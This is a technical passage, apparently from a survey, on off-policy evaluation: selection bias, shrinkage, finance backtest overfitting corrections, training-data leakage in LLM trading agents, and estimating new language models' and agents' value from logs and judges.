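Penalties based on uncertainty have a similar problem with new actions. The policy that gives drug C in 30% of visits has a lower bound of at most 0.47, no matter how long the log is, so a pessimistic method would choose a policy that gives more B instead. The clinic's next log will then contain no patients on C either. Systems that can keep experimenting often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, which Jin and colleagues describe as their penalty with the sign flipped.

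A lower bound can also be wrong if the assumptions behind it are wrong. If doctors had given B only to patients who looked robust, B's success rate would be inflated, and a longer log would narrow the margin around that rate without correcting it.

With very many actions, optimisation may be a bigger problem than uncertainty. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, finds that the usual objectives are so hard to optimise that the search for the best policy becomes the bottleneck. On data sets with up to a million actions, simple objectives that are easier to optimise consistently beat sophisticated estimators. The thesis still uses pessimism, combined with smoothed weights, to deal with noisy estimates.

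### Testing the winner on fresh data

The simplest way to get an estimate that selection doesn't inflate is to choose a policy on one part of the log and score it on the rest. Suppose the team splits its log in half, so that each of the 100 policies has a standard error of 0.071 on each half. The winner's estimate averages about 0.68 on the half used for choosing and 0.50, the true value, on the other half. But estimates from half the log are noisier than estimates from all of it, so the team is more likely to choose the wrong policy when the policies differ.

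*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, gives a rule for deciding whether to deploy a new policy. The analyst sets a minimum value, such as that of the existing policy, and a tolerated error rate, such as 5%. The method uses one part of the log to choose a candidate policy and the other part to compute a lower bound on its value. If the bound is above the minimum, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns no new policy. If the bound is valid, the chance of returning a policy worse than the minimum is at most the tolerated error rate.

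This protection uses up a lot of data. The policy that gives B in 90% of visits improves on the old policy by 0.16. With 1,000 visits for the test, plain weighting would detect that improvement in about 75% of logs. If the clinic uses half of those visits to find the candidate policy, the figure drops to about 49%.

Reusing the test data lets luck affect the choice of policy again. If a team tests 20 policies that are no better than the old one on the same held-out records, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% when their errors are independent. Finance has corrections for such repeated testing, which the next section covers. Held-out records also have the same gaps and confounding as the rest of the old log, so testing on them removes only the error that comes from choosing the luckiest policy. A live trial of the chosen policy can reveal the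 remaining error.

### Shrinking estimates towards what is typical

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose the true values of policies like these vary around an average $c$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If an estimate has a standard error of $e$ and the distributions are bell curves, the corrected estimate is

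$$c + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2}\,(\hat V - c).$$

Shrinkage moves noisier estimates further towards the average. With an average of 0.52 and a $\tau$ of 0.05, the cautious policy's estimate falls from 0.58 to 0.57 and the radical policy's from 0.66 to 0.55, so the cautious policy ranks first. With a $\tau$ of 0.2, the corrected estimates are 0.58 and 0.63, so the radical policy ranks first. The order changes at a $\tau$ of about 0.08. Unlike pessimism, shrinkage can rank the uncertain policy first when large improvements are common.

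If the average and $\tau$ are right, the winner's corrected estimate is no longer too high on average. But Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions, and commenters on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked the same question.

One answer is to estimate them from the scores with a hierarchical model, one of two remedies that Gelman and two colleagues studied in 2007. In the example of 100 equal policies, the scores vary by about 0.05, which is what noise alone would produce. The model would estimate that the policies hardly differ and move the winner's estimate most of the way back to 0.5. This works for 100 variants of the same policy, but it helps little with a new kind of policy, since the others' scores may not indicate what is typical for it.

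### How risky is a shortlist?

Many companies use offline scores to choose a few policies for a live test. Kiyohara and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose judging an evaluation method by the shortlists it produces. For the $k$ policies with the highest scores, they compute

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best true value in the shortlist} - V(\mu)}{\text{standard deviation of the true values in the shortlist}}.$$

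The name comes from a measure investors use to compare returns with risk. Suppose one method shortlists policies for the clinic with true values of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, and another shortlists policies with true values of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.32. The old policy has a value of 0.52. The second shortlist contains the best policy, but the clinic would have to treat patients under a policy with a value of 0.32 to find it. The ratio is 4.9 for the first shortlist and 0.8 for the second.

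Calculating the ratio requires the policies' true values, so it's useful for comparing evaluation methods in a simulator but can't score a real shortlist before the live test. It also tends to be higher when the shortlisted policies have nearly equal values. Three policies worth 0.531, 0.530 and 0.529 would have a ratio of about 13, although the best of them improves on the old policy by only about one percentage point.

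## What does finance show about testing strategies on the past?

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have done on past prices. It is a form of off-policy evaluation, made much easier because the market records a share's price whether or not the strategy would have bought it. The log therefore shows the results of both buying and staying out, so an analyst can score any number of strategies on the same price history without propensities or weights. This works only for trades too small to move the price, because larger ones have the market impact described earlier.

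Overlap is therefore rarely the problem. The usual problems are that people try very many strategies, because each is easy to try, and that markets change.

Trying many strategies on the same past data can produce one that looks good by chance. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu generated 1,000 daily prices at random, so no strategy could have a real advantage. They then tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version looked so good that a standard test gave a less than 1% chance that it had no real merit.

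### The best of many useless strategies

Traders usually score a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation per period and there are $q$ periods in a year, the annual figure is

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

A strategy that earns 8% a year when government bills pay 3%, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

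For a strategy without skill, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, where $y$ is the number of years of data. Switching from daily to hourly prices doesn't reduce it. With one year of data the standard error is about 1, so because of the optimizer's curse, the best of 100 independent strategies without skill should have an estimated Sharpe ratio of about 2.5.

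Bailey and colleagues turn the calculation around to get the *minimum backtest length*. If $E_N$ is the expected highest value among $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, the best of $N$ useless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of $E_N/\sqrt{y}$. To keep that below a target $S$, the analyst needs at least

$$y = \left(\frac{E_N}{S}\right)^2 \text{ years}.$$

The table uses their approximation for $E_N$, which is slightly high for small $N$.

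| Independent strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Years needed to keep it at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

Someone who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data has about a 44% chance of finding one with a Sharpe ratio of at least 1, and with 100 strategies the chance is about 72%. Bailey and colleagues overstate this when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find one. They also call their minimum backtest length necessary but not sufficient, so a longer backtest can still mislead.

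The formula uses the number of independent strategies. Two rules that differ only in averaging prices over 50 or 51 days are almost the same strategy, so a search through thousands of settings may amount to a few dozen real attempts. Undercounting is more common than overcounting, because researchers rarely report how many versions they tried. Bailey and colleagues compare this omission to an old fraud. An adviser emails 10,240 people a forecast for next month's market, telling half of them that it will rise and half that it will fall. Each month he drops those who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and know nothing about the other 10,230.

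Overfitting can also cause losses, not just a lack of gains. In a simulation of random walks with no memory, the strategy that did best in the first half had an average return of zero in the second. When the simulated paths instead tended to return to a fixed level, the best strategies in the first half lost money in the second, because the move that had made them look good reversed.

### Two corrections

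The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, estimates how confident an analyst can be that the winning strategy beats what luck alone would have produced:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{\text{SR}}-\text{SR}_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\widehat{\text{SR}}+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\widehat{\text{SR}}^2}}\right).$$

$\widehat{\text{SR}}$ is the winner's ratio per period, not per year, and $T$ is the number of periods. $\text{SR}_0$ is the best ratio we would expect among the strategies tried if none had skill, and $\Phi$ converts the result to a probability using the bell curve. The denominator adjusts for the returns' skewness $\gamma_3$ and kurtosis $\gamma_4$, a measure of how common extreme values are. A strategy that makes small gains most days and occasionally suffers a huge loss has negative skewness, which lowers the score.

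Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent strategies on a year of daily prices, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3. If it were the only strategy tested, that ratio would give over 99% confidence that it has some skill. But the best of 100 strategies with no skill would be expected to reach 2.5 by luck, and accounting for this lowers the confidence to about 68%. The best strategy would need a ratio of about 4.2 to reach 95%.

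The *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) comes from the same four researchers who derived the minimum length. It measures whether picking the best past performer is a good way to choose. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which applies it to strategies that a language model proposed, gives the steps:

1. Cut the price history into 16 blocks of equal length and calculate every strategy's returns in each.
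2. Choose eight blocks and find the strategy with the best score on them.
3. Rank that strategy against the others on the remaining eight blocks. If it ranks 30th from the bottom out of 100, its relative rank $\omega$ is about 0.30.
4. Calculate $\lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is negative when the winner has fallen into the bottom half. Here it is −0.85.
5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. PBO is the share of them in which $\lambda$ is zero or less.

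PBO should be around 50% if no strategy has any skill, but also if all 100 strategies are equally profitable, because in both cases the winner is a matter of luck. So a high PBO doesn't mean that the chosen strategy will lose money. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) also criticizes the method because its test halves are highly correlated with one another. The 12,870 splits all come from one history, so they provide much less evidence than 12,870 separate tests would.

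Both corrections need records of the strategies that failed, so neither can be calculated from the winner's backtest alone. The deflated ratio needs the number of attempts and how much their scores varied, and PBO needs every strategy's returns over time.

### How strategies do afterwards

Quantopian was a website where amateurs wrote and tested trading algorithms. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, took 888 of these algorithms, developed on data from 2010 to 2015, and ran them on prices from June 2015 to February 2016. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, backtest scores explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later results. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the larger the gap between its backtested and later performance.

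The later period was short, though, so noise would have hidden much of the algorithms' skill. If their true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even five-year backtests without overfitting would have explained only about 8% of the variation in Sharpe ratios over the next eight or nine months. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting, because noise in the later period doesn't explain it.

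Professionals' backtests have also overstated performance. Alpha Architect (2018), an asset manager, summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and sold. The median drop in performance from backtest to live use was 73%.

Academic research offers a way to separate overfitting from changes in the market. Finance journals have published hundreds of *factors*, characteristics such as a low price relative to earnings that seem to predict which shares will do better. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 of these predictors through three periods: the years the original study covered, the years from then until publication, and the years after. Returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. A factor that earned 5% a year in the original study would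 have earned about 3.7% and then 2.1%.

Few investors could have known about a factor before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop before publication as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. On this reading, more than half of the total decline happened because publishing the evaluation changed the returns it had measured.

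Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 published factors and argued that the usual standard of evidence was too weak for so many attempts. Researchers normally accept a result if its average is at least about two standard errors from zero, a *t-statistic* of 2. If all 316 factors were worthless and independent, about 16 would pass by luck. They recommended a threshold of at least 3, which about one of the 316 would pass by luck, and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. For a strategy's return, the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 would need 36 years of data to reach 3.

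Other researchers disagree. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, rebuilt 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, and 98% were significant again. This rules out widespread coding mistakes but provides little evidence about overfitting, because the replications mostly reused the original data.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) answer the overfitting charge more directly in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* They analysed 153 factors with a Bayesian model, which shrinks each estimate towards zero and uses evidence from similar factors to refine it. About 82% of the factors replicated in American data, and most also worked in data from 93 countries. They disagree with Harvey and colleagues mainly about what a large number of factors means. The 153 factors fall into 13 themes, so their successes are less likely to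 be luck than if they were unrelated. If ten different measures of a stock's cheapness all predict returns, each makes the others more credible.

These results are compatible, because a factor can be real and still earn too little to cover its trading costs. The factors McLean and Pontiff studied kept 42% of their original returns on average, which would be surprising if most had been pure luck.

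### When the model has read about the future

Language models add a new problem, because the training data of a model tested on old prices may include what happened next. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes this leakage through the model's weights from leakage through the inputs, where the test data include facts from after the decision. Cleaning the test data removes only leakage through the inputs.

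Small timing errors can leak future information into a strategy's inputs and make it look profitable. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a company's shares for a day after good news and bets against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067% when it could trade only at the next market opening after each headline appeared. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version traded at that day's closing price.

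Wang also asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the confidence interval included zero.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such memories inflate backtests in *Profit Mirage*. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. The market rose about 13% to 14% in both periods. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

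The researchers conclude that the agents were recalling memorised history. When they altered the news, prices and other inputs, the agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions. This fits the explanation, but some of the alterations may not have justified a different prediction. The before-and-after comparison is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all five agents faced the same two periods and a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that market conditions also differ between periods, so a fall after the training cutoff doesn't by itself prove memorisation.

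A longer test can help with the noise. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* They first repeated a six-month test of trading Tesla shares, in which FinMem's reported return had been 62%. In their runs, FinMem returned 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another. They then extended the test to as much of 2004 to 2024 as the data allowed, and to shares chosen by rules instead of for being well known. On randomly chosen shares, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.32 for buying and holding, 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem.

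The choice of shares matters because today's famous companies are the ones that did well. Wang's test used 56 large companies from today's market. Holding them all in equal amounts through 2020 would have earned 40%, compared with 17% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, so an agent that picked at random from this list would have looked skilful.

These long tests covered years that the models had probably read about, and the agents still did badly. Wang also found poor results in 91 runs of six small and mid-sized models, over markets from 2020, 2022 and 2026. He measured each run's *alpha*, the part of its return not explained by holding the market and popular types of share. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. A model can remember how a share moved without using that memory when it trades, so quizzing it on past prices doesn't show how much memory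 inflates its backtest.

A single run is also weak evidence of which model is better. When Wang changed only a model's random seed, its return over the same period shifted by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

Developers of trading agents have mostly not adopted the corrections for repeated trials. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that none used the deflated Sharpe ratio, PBO or any other adjustment. FinMem, for instance, chose its agent's attitude to risk by picking the setting that earned most during the test. It repeated the final run five times, which measures how much the agent's results vary but doesn't correct for choosing the setting from the test results.

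### Removing the leak

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) cites research that found that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. Hiding company names and dates reduces how much the model recalls, but it may still recognise an event from the pattern of prices. A test that starts after the training cutoff is cleaner, but it gets shorter with each new model, and it can't include earlier crashes.

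Even a language model's training cutoff is uncertain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a presidential meeting that November once they told it that its cutoff was later. They accept that it could have guessed the date, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or testing only on events after the model's release.

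Researchers often use past questions to test AI systems that give probabilities for future events, but the choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another.

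Search tools also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, the search engine's ranking reflected later events.

A forecaster can also get a high score by gambling. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election. A model that assumed one winner would have had about an even chance of an excellent score, while a model that allowed for both would have had a middling score whoever won. The top-ranked models will therefore tend to include some that gambled and were lucky, and Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

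Wang tested for leakage through the inputs by replaying each agent's recorded decisions on copies of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen day was random. If anything the agent saw before that day changed, the simulation was leaking. The test caught all 48 leaks he had planted, provided the agent made a decision on the chosen day. It can't detect leakage from information the model memorized in training.

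### What carries over to other fields

Counting attempts is useful in any field where analysts score many policies on one log. The deflated Sharpe ratio's method works for any score with a known standard error. The analyst calculates what the best of $N$ worthless candidates would score, then checks how far the winner exceeds it. An analyst who lets an AI system propose candidates has less excuse for not knowing $N$, because software can log every attempt. *What survives honest evaluation?* describes a system that enforces this logging, so that the calculation includes every strategy in the log.

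Leakage is also a problem outside finance, wherever a language model makes decisions about events that were later written up in public. It is less of a problem for a private log that was never in the training data, such as a record of one clinic's visits.

PBO is harder to transfer because it needs each strategy's result in every block of time, which price records provide. In the clinic example, splitting a log of 1,000 visits into 16 blocks leaves only about six patients on drug B in each, so an estimate for any policy that favours B would be mostly noise.

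The size of the decline after publication doesn't carry over to most medicine. A trading strategy can stop working when other traders copy it, but Drug B won't stop working when other doctors read about it. Fraud detection is closer to finance because criminals adapt to detection methods. Competition also leaves most trading strategies with a true advantage near zero, so a high score is more likely to be luck than in fields where actions often differ greatly in their effects.

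Finance has an easy final test that most fields lack, which is to check a strategy against prices recorded after it was chosen. In one case that Bailey and colleagues praise, Leinweber and Sisk announced a strategy at a conference and published its results on the following six months of prices. They could do this because researchers can calculate from new prices how any small strategy would have done, even if nobody traded on it. If the clinic waited six months without changing its policy, it would have more records of drugs A and B but still none of drug C.

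## How is the method applied to language models and agents?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. This makes it a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. A user's rating can serve as the outcome. A company with a log of rated responses from its old model could in principle use importance weighting to estimate how users would rate a new one.

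The weight of a response with $T$ tokens is a product, as it is for a sequence of treatment decisions:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

If each token in a 200-token response is 5% likelier under the new model, the response's importance weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, while if each is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. If the old model chooses between two tokens with equal probability at every step and the new model splits them 60:40, the average squared weight grows by 4% with each token. After 200 tokens, a million logged responses have an effective sample size of about 390. After 500 tokens, the average squared weight is over 300 million, which makes the log practically useless.

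The probabilities can also be wrong. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) weighted a model's log to evaluate a copy of the same model. Every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26% of the log because the probabilities they computed for logged responses were unreliable.

The same product of token ratios arises when a language model is trained on responses from a slightly older version of itself. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard shortcut, which adds the ratios instead of multiplying them. When the two versions are identical, the sum and the product have the same slope, so a small training step based on the sum goes in the right direction. The sum doesn't work for evaluation, because when the models are identical it multiplies each response's score by the response's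 length. Even for training, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) calls the shortcut an approximation whose error needs controlling.

### Weighting the kind of response

An analyst can keep the weights small by weighting features of an action instead of the action itself. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, proposed this for settings such as film recommendation, where there may be thousands of films but only a few genres. If $e$ stands for the features, the *marginalised* weight is

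$$w(x,e) = \frac{p(e \mid x,\pi)}{p(e \mid x,\mu)},$$

the probability that the new policy produces an action with those features, divided by the old policy's probability of doing so.

Suppose a support chatbot's responses fall into three kinds:

| Kind of response | Old model | New model | Weight | Users satisfied, from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 60% |
| Clarifying question | 10% | 30% | 3 | 80% |
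| Refusal | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 20% |

Average satisfaction in the log is 54%, and the weighted estimate for the new model is 62%. No weight exceeds 3, regardless of response length.

The estimate is right on average if the old model sometimes produced every kind of response that the new one will, and if only the kind affects whether the user is satisfied. The second assumption is strong. Suppose half of the old model's direct answers were terse and satisfied 70% of users, and the other half were detailed and satisfied 50%. If all of the new model's direct answers are detailed, its true value is 56%.

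Saito and Joachims give a formula for this bias:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a<b}\mu(a \mid x,e)\,\mu(b \mid x,e)\,\big(q(x,a,e)-q(x,b,e)\big)\big(w(x,b)-w(x,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are actions that share the same features and $q$ is an action's expected outcome. The bias is large if the features don't distinguish the actions, the actions have different results, and the new policy favours one of them much more than the old policy did. For the chatbot it comes to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.71, or six percentage points.

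Adding "terse or detailed" as a feature would remove this bias, but every extra feature makes the weights more uneven. If the features identified each response exactly, the weights would equal the original product. Saito and Joachims therefore suggest leaving out less relevant features and accepting some bias. The gain can be large when there are many actions. In their experiments with a fixed number of records, the mean squared error of plain weighting grew more than 300-fold as the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000.

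The method can evaluate a response that isn't in the log only by assuming it would do as well as logged responses of the same kind. If the new chatbot starts issuing refunds, which the old one never did, the log has no data on them.

Good action features are hard to define by hand. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) trains a model to predict outcomes and uses its intermediate calculations as the features. These features outperformed predefined ones on synthetic and real data. Aouali applies a similar idea to the direct method, using a model in which actions share hidden factors. This model's advantage over ordinary outcome models grew with the number of actions.

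### Treating the tool or the style as the action

Many decisions about a language model, such as which of two prompts to use or when the model should search the web, are much smaller than choosing a whole response. If the model stays the same, a developer can treat such a decision as the action and the wording of the response as part of the randomness in the outcome.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applies off-policy evaluation to a health coach that analysed data from users' wearable devices. In each turn the coach used web search, code, email or no tool, and answered concisely or in detail, which makes eight possible actions. Seven students rated 280 of the 350 turns in their 23 sessions. With so few actions the weights stayed manageable, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap of 50.

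The researchers compared four policies. They used self-normalised weights to score tool success and engagement, and a doubly robust estimator to score satisfaction. The total score weights these three measures according to the user's health literacy.

| Policy | Tool success and engagement | Satisfaction | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
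| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the highest total but scores lower than never using one in the other two columns. Its lead therefore seems to depend on the literacy weights, which count tool success more heavily for people with high health literacy. The intervals also overlap.

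Ozolcer and Bae stress that the average doesn't show the harm to some users. Always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But Ozolcer and Bae divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one person.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and narrow, and that they had to reconstruct the propensities from the log. Their model of when the coach used tools was only moderately well calibrated, with an average error of about 16 percentage points. They evaluated each turn separately and make no claim about the value of a policy over a whole conversation. The pilot shows that the calculation is possible with real users, but it is too small to be a basis for choosing a policy. Even a larger log of this kind could not be used to evaluate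 a new model, because the same action, such as "search the web and answer concisely", would produce different text.

### Running the new model and grading its answers

A company can run a new language model on last month's prompts without showing users the answers, whereas testing a new policy in a clinic requires treating patients. Grading the answers is still expensive. Teams often use a second language model as a judge, but these judges tend to prefer long, elaborate answers whether or not they are better.

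Landesberg and Narayan calibrate the judge by obtaining trusted grades for a small sample of responses and fitting a curve that converts the judge's scores into those grades. They then apply the curve to the judge's scores for all of the new model's responses. They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, with five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The trusted grades came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can substitute for an expensive model, but not that it can substitute for people.

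Running the models and scoring their new responses with the calibrated judge ranked 94.4% of policy pairs correctly. Self-normalised weighting of the log ranked only 38% correctly, which is worse than chance. A doubly robust estimator that used both the new responses and the log ranked 94.1% correctly, so adding the log did not improve accuracy.

Landesberg and Narayan also adjusted the weights to make them less extreme. This raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the ranking accuracy was only 47%. Like shrinkage, the adjustment pulls the estimate for every model towards the log's raw average. The underlying problem was that only 19% to 49% of the logged responses looked like something the new models would typically write. They advise against using the log if this share is below 70%, and only near-copies of the old model met that threshold.

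A calibration fitted to the old model's responses may not suit the new model's. Landesberg and Narayan check this by getting trusted grades for a few of the new responses. The calibration passed for three of the policies but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on average. The method reports no value when the check fails. Because the check uses new data, it also works for responses unlike any in the log. In the clinic example, this would mean giving drug C to some patients.

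Sometimes people have graded the old model's responses but nobody has yet graded the new one's. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, start with a judge's average score for the new responses and add a correction for the judge's errors, measured on the old ones:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat g$ is the judge's score, $g_i$ is the human grade, $z_i$ is an old prompt and response, and $\tilde z_j$ is a new one. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are computed without the models' probabilities. The method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then chooses weights that make the weighted old texts match the new ones as closely as possible. An old response gets more weight if the new model writes similar responses.

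Xiang and colleagues tested this by estimating how often people would prefer a model's responses to those of competing models. The judge combined several small language models. The table gives the average error in percentage points over ten runs.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Judge with an unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
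| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| One large judge, uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

OTROPE had the smallest error for all three models. But for Claude, its error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so its lead of about two points is weak evidence that it is more accurate for that model.

The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar texts, and that the old responses cover the same range of meanings as the new ones. If the new model writes something unlike anything in the log, the method still estimates the judge's error from the nearest old responses. The method also needs a lot of data. If the texts vary in ten independent ways, halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many graded responses.

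Running the new model on stored prompts and grading its responses can replace off-policy evaluation if each prompt contains everything the model would have seen and a grader can judge the response directly. Coding tasks graded by tests usually meet both conditions. This approach cannot measure whether a user would come back next month, because the user never saw the new response. Long conversations are also a problem, since the user's second message would have depended on the new model's first reply. Old prompts about public events carry a risk of leakage, as in backtests.

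### Users who choose the model they rate

User ratings are often the outcome a company cares about most, but many services let users pick the model, which can bias comparisons of logged ratings. Suppose half of the users like short answers and half like long ones. Model A writes short answers, which satisfy 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. Model B writes long ones, which satisfy 40% and 70%. Each model would satisfy 55% of users if everyone used it. But if 90% of each group picks the model that suits it, the logged satisfaction rate is 75% for A and 67% for B.

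This is unmeasured confounding, because the user's taste affects both the choice and the rating. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that an analyst can recover each model's true value from two other sources. The first is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and the second is a replay of every model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how users in general rate a given response $m$ to a prompt $x$, a quantity they call $r^*(x,m)$. The replay shows which responses each model $a$ would write. The model's value for that prompt is then

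$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{replay of } a}\big[r^*(x,m)\big].$$

The proof needs several conditions besides random assignment:

- The replay must reproduce what the model would have written, and the experiment must cover the same range of responses.
- A user must rate a response the same way whether they picked the model or received it by lottery.
- A user's hidden tastes must not affect the response except through the stored prompt. This fails in a conversation of several turns, where users steer the model.
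- The experiment's prompts must come from the population that the company cares about.

The proof covers only models that were in the experiment. The large log of models that users chose themselves isn't needed, but it can reduce noise. Jin and Syrgkanis measured how much it helps, using summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models. A language model had scored the summaries, and the researchers simulated four types of user, their choices and the random assignments. They used each method to recommend a model for each article and measured the average loss compared with the best choice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

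With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, the loss was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the log. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. The biased log alone also did well in this test, so the simulated confounding wasn't strong enough to spoil most recommendations. When the researchers made the simulated users more demanding, the average loss was about 0.048 for the log alone and 0.038 for the experiment alone. The researchers advise companies to confirm any choice with a live randomised test.

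### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as clicking through a website, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Replaying stored inputs doesn't work after the first step, because the next page depends on what the agent clicked.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a simulator on the old agent's logs. The new agent chooses an action, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and a separate model predicts the reward. The simulator is a diffusion model, which refines random noise in steps into a numerical summary of the next page. Because it produces the whole summary at once, an early mistake can't corrupt the rest of the page as it could in a simulator that writes word by word. Errors can still build up from one page to the next.

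The simulator also favours pages on which the new agent's likely next actions fit well. This could overstate the agent's performance, because a real website's response to a click doesn't depend on which agent clicked. But removing this feature made the rankings worse. In a single run on an online-shopping task, the rank correlation with the true results fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

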